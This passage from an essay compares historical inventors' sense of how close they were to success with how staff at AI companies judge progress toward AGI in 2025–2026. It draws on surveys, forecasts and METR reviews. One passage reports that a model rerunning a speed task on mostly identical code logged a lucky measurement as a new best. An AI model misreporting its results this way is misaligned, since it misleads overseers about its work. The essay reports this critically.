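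Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument from understanding could say that Wright was correct to feel far from flight, because he didn't yet understand wings. That is fair if closeness is measured by the number of missing ideas. But on that measure the silence claim is much less reassuring, because a builder who honestly says "I don't know how to do this" may learn how within a few months.

Octave Chanute, the engineer to whom Wright wrote in 1908, had judged the situation better. He had written a history of attempts at flight and had watched some of the 1901 glides, which he thought were better than anyone had managed before. He urged the brothers not to stop. Chanute was comparing them with earlier experimenters, while Wright was comparing the glider with his own calculations. (Chanute was hardly reckless. In public that year he would say only that there was some hope of people flying for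 some limited purposes.)

### Fermi's ten percent

The Fermi story comes from reminiscences that the physicist Leo Szilard recorded about twenty years after the conversation, published in *The Intellectual Migration*. In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. If the split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard wanted physicists to keep this possibility secret from Germany, and he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi.

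Fermi's response to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that they may die of it.

Fermi was estimating the chance of a physical fact that nobody had measured, not how many years a reactor would take. (Yudkowsky, who had lost the source, also writes in the fire-alarm essay that a year later Fermi put nuclear power fifty years away.) There were reasonable grounds for doubt. Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who had explained fission, at first thought that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, there would be no deposits of it left in the ground. This reasoning fails because slow neutrons mostly split uranium-235,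 which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and the rest absorbs many of the neutrons.

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium for a neutron source. On March 3, about a month after the conversation, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi soon saw them too, in an experiment he designed. By April, teams in Paris and New York had estimated between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct average is about 2.5.

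Leo Szilard believed in the nuclear chain reaction for five years and gave up just as other people found what he needed. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea to September 12, 1933, when he had just read about a lecture on splitting atoms. But he had the wrong elements in mind, first beryllium and later indium. On December 21, 1938, after experiments ruled out indium, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiments that revealed fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal.

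In the spring Szilard made the opposite mistake. He, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that uranium in water gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to conclude that the combination would sustain a chain reaction. Then a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons. Removing some of the water would not help, because the uranium would then absorb more. By July Szilard had calculated that graphite looked much more promising than water.

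In 1934, Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and found new kinds of radioactivity, which they plausibly but wrongly attributed to elements heavier than uranium. They had in fact split uranium atoms, but neither they nor the other leading laboratories realized it for four years. This counts against the idea that a builder who had succeeded would at least notice.

### Builders who saw the end coming

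The Wrights regained their confidence as they gathered new data on wings. They used the data in their 1902 glider and made hundreds of glides with it. On about one glide in fifty, it slid sideways into the sand, however hard the pilot worked the controls. Orville worked out one night that the fixed tail was making the slide worse, so the brothers made the tail movable and connected it to the controls that twisted the wings. By the end of October they believed they could build a powered machine that would fly, and they flew one 14 months later.

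The Wright brothers could now predict how untested parts would perform. They calculated that their propellers would need 305 turns a minute to give 100 pounds of thrust, and measured 302. In November 1903 Chanute warned that the drive chains would waste far more power than they had allowed for, and they worried until a test with weights supported their estimate. After a failed attempt on December 14, Wilbur wrote home that final success was no longer in question, and they flew on December 17.

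Few outsiders could have known how close powered flight was. The best-known American project belonged to Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution. Its last failure came only nine days before the Wrights' flight, according to *American Heritage*. Earlier that autumn, a *New York Times* editorial had suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop.

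Fermi had an even better measure of progress. Physicists use *k* (a different *k* from Smeaton's) for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's team could estimate *k* without building a reactor. They stacked a smaller pile of graphite and uranium, put a neutron source at the bottom, measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out toward the top, and calculated *k* for an unlimited pile of the same materials. In September 1941 they got 0.87. With purer materials and better arrangements, *k* passed 1 in the summer of 1942.

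From then on, Fermi knew that a large enough pile would work, and he could calculate how large it had to be. On December 2, 1942, he had a colleague pull out the last control rod a little at a time and predicted what the instruments would show after each step. He was sure enough of the result to stop for lunch. He knew because physicists had already built dozens of smaller piles. The American Nuclear Society writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, but that is true only of a full-sized pile.

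Fermi could measure a number that rose as the work improved, and he knew from theory exactly how high it had to go to sustain a chain reaction. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how high their measurements must go to reach artificial general intelligence.

The atomic bomb is the best case of people seeing a long way ahead. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, wrote a short memorandum on what would happen if someone separated out pure uranium-235. They calculated that roughly a pound would be enough for a chain reaction and that a bomb of a few kilograms was practical. This was an advance, because most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. But a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, and the separation method they had in mind didn't work with uranium gas. They were right that a bomb was possible, and underestimating the uranium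 it needed probably helped to get the work started.

A British committee estimated in July 1941 that the material for a first atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. In January 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor work in Chicago, set a schedule for building a plutonium bomb and later included it in his memoir.

| Step | Compton's target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a chain reaction is possible | July 1942 | Summer 1942 |
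| Achieve one | January 1943 | December 2, 1942 |
| Extract plutonium made in a reactor | January 1944 | About the end of 1943 |
| Have a bomb | January 1945 | Tested July 16, 1945 |

Compton's three-year forecast was off by about six months, which is much better than the students did with their theses. His colleagues were less sure. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, bet him a five-cent cigar that he would not get a chain reaction by the end of the year. The schedule also left out some steps. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb design they had planned, and Los Alamos had to reorganize around a much harder one. The uranium bomb did not have this problem. On December 30, 1944, General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, wrote that it should be ready about August 1, 1945, and it was ready on July 31.

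### Close, but not finished

Andrew Wiles spent seven years, mostly in secret, on Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the seventeenth century. On June 23, 1993, Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge. That August, a colleague checking the manuscript asked about one step, and Wiles found that he couldn't justify it.

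In December 1993 Andrew Wiles told other mathematicians that he expected to finish soon the calculation missing from his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using the ideas from his lectures. He worked on it without success through most of 1994, from January with his former student Richard Taylor, and by September he was close to giving up. On September 19 he was trying to understand exactly why his method failed, and the reason showed him that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would work if he combined the two.

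Wiles was therefore right in 1993 that he was close to a proof, but he had not finished it as he thought. His December forecast came true nine months later, but only with an idea he had not included in it. The day before he succeeded, he felt further from a proof than he had for more than a year.

Wiles believed for two months that his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was complete when it wasn't, even though he understood it better than anyone else and mathematics has an unusually clear test for success. A builder of AGI, who has no agreed test, could easily make the same mistake.

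### AI's false alarms

Herbert Simon had good reasons to be confident about artificial intelligence. He and Allen Newell had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1957 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

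Simon's mistake was easy to make because his program worked. It proved theorems from a short list of axioms, which looks like one of the hardest things people do, so he could reasonably expect easier things to follow. But tasks that are easy for people are often hard to program, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is a more awkward case because it had what looked like a roadmap. The 1983 plan set dates and performance targets for each component it needed, such as computer vision, speech recognition and programs that reasoned from rules. Together the components were to produce a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. The plan resembled Compton's schedule, but DARPA had no theory of why faster machines with more rules would add up to intelligence, while Compton could use physical theory to explain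 why his parts would add up to a bomb. In 1987 the new head of the responsible office sharply cut the funding for AI.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was an attempt to give a computer common sense by typing in rules one at a time. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Three decades later, Cyc had about a hundred times that many rules and had taken more than 1,000 person-years, but it still had nothing like a person's common sense.

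In a 2001 passage that the researcher Ben Garfinkel later found, Yudkowsky expected his small institute's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how he suddenly lost this belief in late 2002, when he looked back at the designs he had proposed in 1997 and asked what they would have done, "insofar as they were coherent enough" to do anything. The doubts he had kept to himself all surfaced at once, and he realized that he had not been changing his mind for six years. He also stopped measuring himself against rivals and saw "the sheer blank wall" in front of him.

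Hobbyists regularly announce that they are about to finish an AGI. When one did so on an online forum, a reader was willing to accept a chance of about 1 in 10 million for an amateur making a serious effort. Suppose that is the base rate, that every amateur who is close knows it, and that only 1 in 100 of the others believes the same. An amateur who announces that they are close then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. The announcement should raise our estimate of the chance a hundredfold, but the chance is still too small for anyone to believe the claim. Yudkowsky worried that professional researchers sounded much the same when they thought they would have AGI in two years. Their base rate is surely higher, but nobody can say by how much.

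Flight was also predicted too early. In 1809 George Cayley, who did much to found the science of wings, was "perfectly confident" that people would soon travel by air. Thomas Jefferson, who wasn't building anything, came nearer the truth in a letter of 1822, when he guessed that flight by purely mechanical means would need some principle not yet generally known. Both statements are in Great Aviation Quotes.

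### Far away and aware of it

There are fewer stories about builders who know they have a long way to go. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reportedly said that it needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and that it might take five to 500 years. Yudkowsky concluded in late 2002 that he, too, had a long way to go.

By 1942 the leading physicists in Germany's uranium project had correctly judged that they could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war. But when their British captors told them about Hiroshima in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. He knew how far his own team was from a bomb and assumed that nobody else could be much nearer. An AI company that correctly judges itself far from AGI could be just as wrong about its competitors.

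### Which stories people repeat

Here are the main cases together.

| | Thought they were close | Did not think they were close |
|---|---|---|
| **Close** | The Wrights from late 1902; Szilard from January 1939; Fermi from mid-1942; Wiles in 1993 | Wilbur Wright in August 1901; Szilard in December 1938; Fermi in early 1939; Wiles in September 1994 |
| **Not close** | Cayley in 1809; Simon in 1957 and 1965; DARPA in 1983; Yudkowsky in 2001 | Germany's uranium project in 1942; McCarthy; Yudkowsky from late 2002 |

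Wright, Szilard and Fermi fill both halves of the top row. Each became more confident after learning a new fact, not by becoming a better judge of his own work. That makes it hard to sort builders into those who can sense how close they are and those who can't. Wiles went from confidence to near despair even as he was getting closer.

A hit rate calculated from these names would be misleading, because people remember and repeat surprises. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Wright's fifty-year prediction, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, retells Fermi's "Nuts!" for readers concerned about AI. Hardly anyone repeats Wright's letter of December 14 or Groves's memorandum about August 1, because expectations that came true make dull stories.

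Retelling surprises more often than correct expectations can greatly distort the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 builders were close and 80 of them knew it. If writers retell one in 40 of the correct expectations and half of the surprises, readers will hear about 2 builders who knew and 10 who did not. They will conclude that 83% of builders did not know, when the true figure is 20%.

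Other cases are missing from the historical record. Wilbur Wright came close to quitting in 1901. If he had, somebody else would eventually have flown, and nobody would list Wright among the people who were close and did not know it. He would seem to have sensibly recognized that the problem was too hard. Many other people may have quit when they were close, and historians have no good way to find them. Failed optimists are also forgotten unless they were as famous as Simon or had government funding.

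Although these cases were selected, one builder who was close and didn't know it is enough to show that builders don't always know when they are close. Szilard's letter of December 21, 1938, is better evidence of this than either of the famous remarks, because he wrote it at the time and acted on it.

### How long beforehand they knew

In each success, the builders had good reason for confidence only after they had settled the main theoretical question. The amount of warning this gave varied enormously.

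| Goal | When success became a reasonable expectation | Success | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb | July 1941 | August 1945 | 4 years |
| Powered flight | October 1902 | December 1903 | 14 months |
| First reactor | Summer 1942 | December 1942 | About 4 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 19, 1994 | September 19, 1994 | None |

The dates in the second column partly reflect hindsight. In June 1993 Wiles also thought, wrongly, that the theory was settled, and Fermi and Szilard made the same mistake when they were working with water. A builder's feeling that the last question is closed is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with successful predictions, such as the Wrights' 302 turns a minute.

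The makers of earlier breakthroughs had more notice of success when a lot of construction remained after the last big idea. Groves's staff had years of notice because they had to build enormous factories to separate uranium. Wiles had little because he only had to write his proof down. A builder of AGI might get years of notice if the final stage is building data centers, and perhaps none if it is an idea that existing computers can run immediately.

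Builders can also succeed without settling the theory. When the Wrights went to the library to learn how propellers work, they found that ships had used them for about a century, though no one could calculate a propeller's performance in advance. If a boat was too slow, engineers tried a propeller of a different size. This trial and error worked because even a poor propeller moves a boat a little, whereas an airplane with slightly too little thrust stays on the ground. The Wrights therefore had to work out a theory before they could fly, and that theory let them know beforehand that they would.

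AI has developed more like the ship's propeller. Each model has been useful enough to sell, and companies have built better ones largely by trial and error, without a theory of what intelligence requires. They can go a long way like this, possibly all the way to artificial general intelligence, without having to learn what they would need to know to judge how far they still had to go.

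## Whether people inside today's AI companies know more

Nobody at an AI company can calculate how close they are to artificial general intelligence, the way Fermi could calculate how close his pile was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. But the staff see the company's experiments, including the ones that fail, while the public sees only the models that are released. So the staff might be better judges than outsiders, unless working there biases them.

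### What insiders can see

Insiders can use new models before the public. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company released a version of Model 3 in November as Claude Mythos 5.2. By then Anthropic had had Model 3 for two or three months, in a form better at AI research than the released version. It also had Model 4, which it had not released. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies can run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary customer can.

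Companies also keep records. The records Anthropic showed METR covered how efficiently its training methods had used computing power over the years, how much it spent on running AI agents, and which people had produced which advances. Outsiders rarely learn about failed attempts, so they can't tell whether a new model was a company's first try or its ninth. Insiders know how many of their own company's attempts have failed (the empty drawers in the desk puzzle), but they know much less about other companies' attempts.

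Most of this knowledge concerns the near future. Someone who used Model 4 in October had a fair idea of what the public would get next. But if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, that person has hardly any advantage in guessing when AGI will arrive.

People inside AI companies can find it hard to measure even AI's current effect on their work. In a statement responding to METR's report, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the statement.

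### What can distort their judgment

Insiders have money at stake, and a company that is selling shares has reason to sound close to something valuable. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told the interviewer Patel that his company, Safe Superintelligence, was raising funds at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta tried to buy it. In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much AI was speeding up its own work. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited them and that the company had filed to go public only days earlier.

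An AI company can also have reason to sound further from artificial general intelligence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company made for itself, calls for stronger precautions once AI can replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and an estimate just under double would let it avoid the stronger precautions.

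Hiring also affects what AI company staff believe, because people who think AGI is centuries away seldom take jobs building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 researchers think AGI is near, and that 30% of those and 5% of the rest join AI companies. The companies would then employ 60 people who think AGI is near and 40 who don't. A poll would find the belief among 60% of their staff, compared with 20% of the whole field, even if nobody had learned anything secret by joining.

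People who work together also come to share opinions. Sutskever told Patel that the word "scaling" had shaped what everyone tried, because it suggested what to do and gave companies a low-risk way to spend money. He thought there were now fewer ideas than companies. He also suspected that teams, without quite meaning to, design training with the standard tests in mind because they want good scores on release day. If he is right, the scores that staff see every day overstate the models' abilities.

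### Knowing how and knowing when

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date in that sentence. Other leaders have given dates without claiming to know how to build it. Neither claim implies the other. A company that knows how to build AGI may not know when it will have the money and data centers to do so, and someone who has no idea how to build it can still guess a date from how fast the field has moved.

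Altman's claim is stronger, since it amounts to saying that OpenAI was on Levin and Maas's runway. Yet seven months later he named continuous learning as a missing piece. He may have believed that OpenAI knew how to achieve it, or he may have meant an easier goal by AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but outsiders can't tell which.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made one of the more precise forecasts. Futu reports that he gave a 60% chance that AI would be building its own successors by the end of 2028.

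| Speaker | Said in | What they were predicting | When they expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to the White House | March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | AGI | 5 to 10 years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | A true AI researcher (a company goal) | March 2028 |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
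| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Much the same as Anthropic in 2025 | Possibly 1 to 2 years, possibly much longer |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2 to 3 years |

In March 2025 Hassabis expected AGI between 2030 and 2035, and by October 2026 he expected it between late 2028 and late 2029. He may have learned something at work that changed his estimate, but anyone who followed the public models could have made a similar change.

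His colleague Shane Legg has hardly changed his date. In 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, Legg wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028. In 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He had based the estimate largely on the growth of computing power, which anyone could look up, and thirteen years inside a leading laboratory gave him no reason to revise it. He may well turn out to be right, but the reason would be a public trend rather than anything he learned at DeepMind.

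### Five to twenty years

Sutskever's interview with Patel is the clearest case of a date given without a method. He said current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out", and added, "The 'It' we don't know how to build." He thinks today's models lack the ability to generalize, and compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He and Patel agreed that another student, who practices for 100 hours and does almost as well, would have the better career. Asked when a machine would learn as well as a person, Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20" years.

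One critic found this hard to take seriously. When Patel pressed Sutskever on how a machine could learn like that, he said he had many opinions but couldn't discuss them because companies now keep such ideas secret. The critic complained that leading figures in AI often skip over how to build AGI and talk at length about the world that will follow. A reader who agreed asked why the answer was five to twenty years rather than five to twenty months or fifty to two hundred years. The same reader pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher, gave a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023 and repeated it in 2024 and 2025. Taken literally, each repetition moves the predicted dates a year later.

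The critic is right that nobody can examine an estimate given without reasons. But not knowing how to do something is a poor reason to think it is far off, as Wilbur Wright's experience showed. Someone could defend a range like Sutskever's by counting how often the field has had a large new idea and guessing that it needs one or two more. That would be an outside view, and it would depend little on his secret research.

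After a year, the evidence on Sutskever's more specific claims is mixed. Progress has not petered out, since METR found that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled. But METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, which fits his claim that the "age of scaling" was giving way to an "age of research".

Patel also tried to infer from behavior what Sutskever would not tell him. He pointed out that Sutskever's co-founder had left for Meta, which seemed unlikely if the company were making many breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta's offer had let the co-founder turn shares into cash, and that nobody else had gone. Outsiders often reason as Patel did, but people change jobs for many reasons, and the co-founder could have left whether or not the company was making breakthroughs.

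### Asking the staff

Anthropic has come closest to directly testing whether insiders can recognize a milestone. Before releasing some models, it has asked some of its researchers whether the new model could replace a junior colleague, and it publishes their answers in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In September 2025, none of seven researchers thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do all the work of a junior researcher, and in November, none of 18 thought Claude Opus 4.5 could.

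In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the 11 whose answers it found reassuring. It concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. One of them never answered the question as Anthropic meant it.

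METR had other complaints about the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance of automating junior researchers by May would have been startling. The survey's text said that it was a main input for ruling the danger level in or out, and the key question sat under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because the programmers in its trial had misjudged it. METR agreed that the model was not dangerous in this way, but mostly for other reasons, including that after months of public use there was no credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

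In April 2026 Anthropic asked 18 people whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as it had in February, but this time it did not.

The published results rose from none in February to five in April, but most of that apparent jump came from leaving out the follow-up conversations in April. The first answers hardly changed, going from 5 out of 16 (31%) to 5 out of 18 (28%). With so few people, nobody can tell whether opinion inside the company changed.

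Anthropic based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on daily experience with the model rather than on the survey. Its formal tests were no longer useful because the model beat the thresholds for top human performance on every research task. Anthropic concluded from daily use that the model did "not seem close" to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Staff said it was poor at managing a vague week-long task, checking its work and choosing what was worth doing. In one case, while trying to make a program run faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

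Anthropic began relying on its own sense of the model just as the tests that outsiders could have checked ran out. It admitted that the basis for this kind of judgment is hard to show to outsiders, so the public can't easily check it. In July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that such decisions now rested on "vibes" and that there was no sign of anyone fixing this.

### Four times, then twelve times

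In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees also estimated how much Mythos Preview had multiplied their output, and the median answer was four, according to The Decoder. The company thought the true figure was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was much more skeptical. If the claim were true in the plainest sense, Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having no AI but technical employees who all worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, which the paper considered very unlikely.

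By October the figure had reached twelve, double what people had reported a few months earlier. It came from informal polls in the company's Slack chat. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

An employee who says AI makes them twelve times as fast may be describing the part of the job they notice most. Suppose AI makes a researcher twelve times as fast at half of the job and no faster at the other half. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes about 54, so the researcher is about 1.85 times as fast overall. That is close to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, but the one-half share is invented for this example, and progress also depends on computing power and luck.

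Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the spring of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from that figure how much more a researcher was getting done. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried showed that output had more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

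### An acceleration noticed late

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident of this. On November 5 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. METR had also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

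Later in November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and estimated its pace of progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28. It judged that the model had not doubled the speed of its research. thezvi objected that 32 of the company's 100 recalculations came out at two or more, so Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

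In that document to shareholders, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic wrote that in the past it had not identified "a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after it has occurred", and that this might happen again. The warning about the future means little, because lawyers fill such documents with warnings about everything that could go wrong. But the admission about the past counts against the awareness claim. Anthropic had every reason to watch for such an acceleration, and a builder that can overlook a change in its own speed could also overlook how close it is to the goal.

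### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers include many people outside the companies. In the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited, researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. When Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, the date was 2060. In 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences, and the date was 2047.

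The researchers' median date moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen in the seventh. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Most respondents seem to have changed their minds after seeing the same releases as the public, and if any had expected such progress, they were too few to shift the median in 2022.

Wording still made a large difference. In 2023, researchers asked about all occupations gave 2116, 69 years later than those asked about all tasks. People who are given a year and asked for a probability also tend to imply later dates than people who are given a probability and asked for a year. None of these effects is large enough to hide the change after ChatGPT, but any single year quoted from such a survey depends partly on how the question was asked.

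Some of the predictions researchers made in 2016 can now be checked. They expected machines to translate as well as amateurs by 2024, which was about right. They also expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do that in 2022.

### Insiders' predictions that came due

Company leaders have made some definite predictions too. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said that this had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. Yet in June 2026 the company put AI's share of the code it had merged into its products at just over 80%. Leadership's estimate passed 90% only if scripts and experimental code counted as well, as The Decoder reports. By the stricter measure Amodei was at least nine months too early, even about his own company. He was still much nearer the truth than anyone who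 had expected little change, because the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. (The episode also shows why people shouldn't score their own forecasts.)

Amodei did better in August 2023, when he guessed that within two or three years a model could talk for an hour much like a well-educated person. Altman predicted in June 2025 that systems that could reach new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November is hard to describe as anything but a new insight.

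Other predictions failed badly. Hinton, who was then working part-time at Google, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Radiologists still had plenty of work ten years later. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Few people besides Musk would say that this happened.

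A few targets are hard to score. In October 2025, Altman set OpenAI a goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. A month after that deadline, OpenAI's agents were completing just under half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Whether that meets the goal depends on how capable an intern is assumed to be.

### Experts against skilled forecasters

The fairest comparisons come from contests in which people make numerical forecasts on the same questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts in various fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Three of the questions concerned the best scores AI would reach on standard tests by mid-2025. Another was whether an AI would by then have performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest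 for the best high-school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute later published the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 44% | 20% |
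| Olympiad gold | 9% | 2% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. But all four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve, so these errors are closer to one mistake than to four. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, including those about other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

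An earlier contest went much the same way. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid skilled forecasters to predict AI test scores. They expected a score of about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt also asked his student Alexander Wei to forecast the score for July 2025. Wei guessed 30% and thought other people were too optimistic. By that month he was at OpenAI, where he led the work on the system that reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad.

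Experience inside a company didn't guarantee a better guess either. In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, published their odds that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky, who had never worked at such a company, gave it at least 16%. An AI did reach gold level in time, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though one question isn't enough to tell who is the better forecaster.

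### Which way the errors run

On this evidence, people who work on AI have probably been somewhat better than skilled generalists at predicting test scores, but it is less clear that secret information is the reason. The experts in the 2022 tournament mostly did not work at the leading companies, and a person who always expects fast progress would have scored well in these years without special knowledge. METR's findings about Anthropic are a small test of this. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. thezvi, who also had no inside access, was not surprised, and thought the companies' staff had been telling everybody for some time. Listening to the staff would have helped Greenblatt more than reading the company's public report in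 August.

The errors also run in both directions, depending on the kind of question. Nearly everyone guessed too low about how well AI would do on tests with definite answers, but insiders guessed too early about when AI would take over a job, as Hinton did about radiology and Amodei about code. Builders spend their days looking at tests, which leave out the vague, long and unchecked parts of a job.

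An insider's date for artificial general intelligence could therefore be too late if AGI means solving hard problems, and too early if it means replacing workers. The forecast Anthropic sent to the White House, which has until early 2027 to come true, may soon be an example of both. By November 2026 an AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the leading models still could not design a test of AI that METR's staff found useful.
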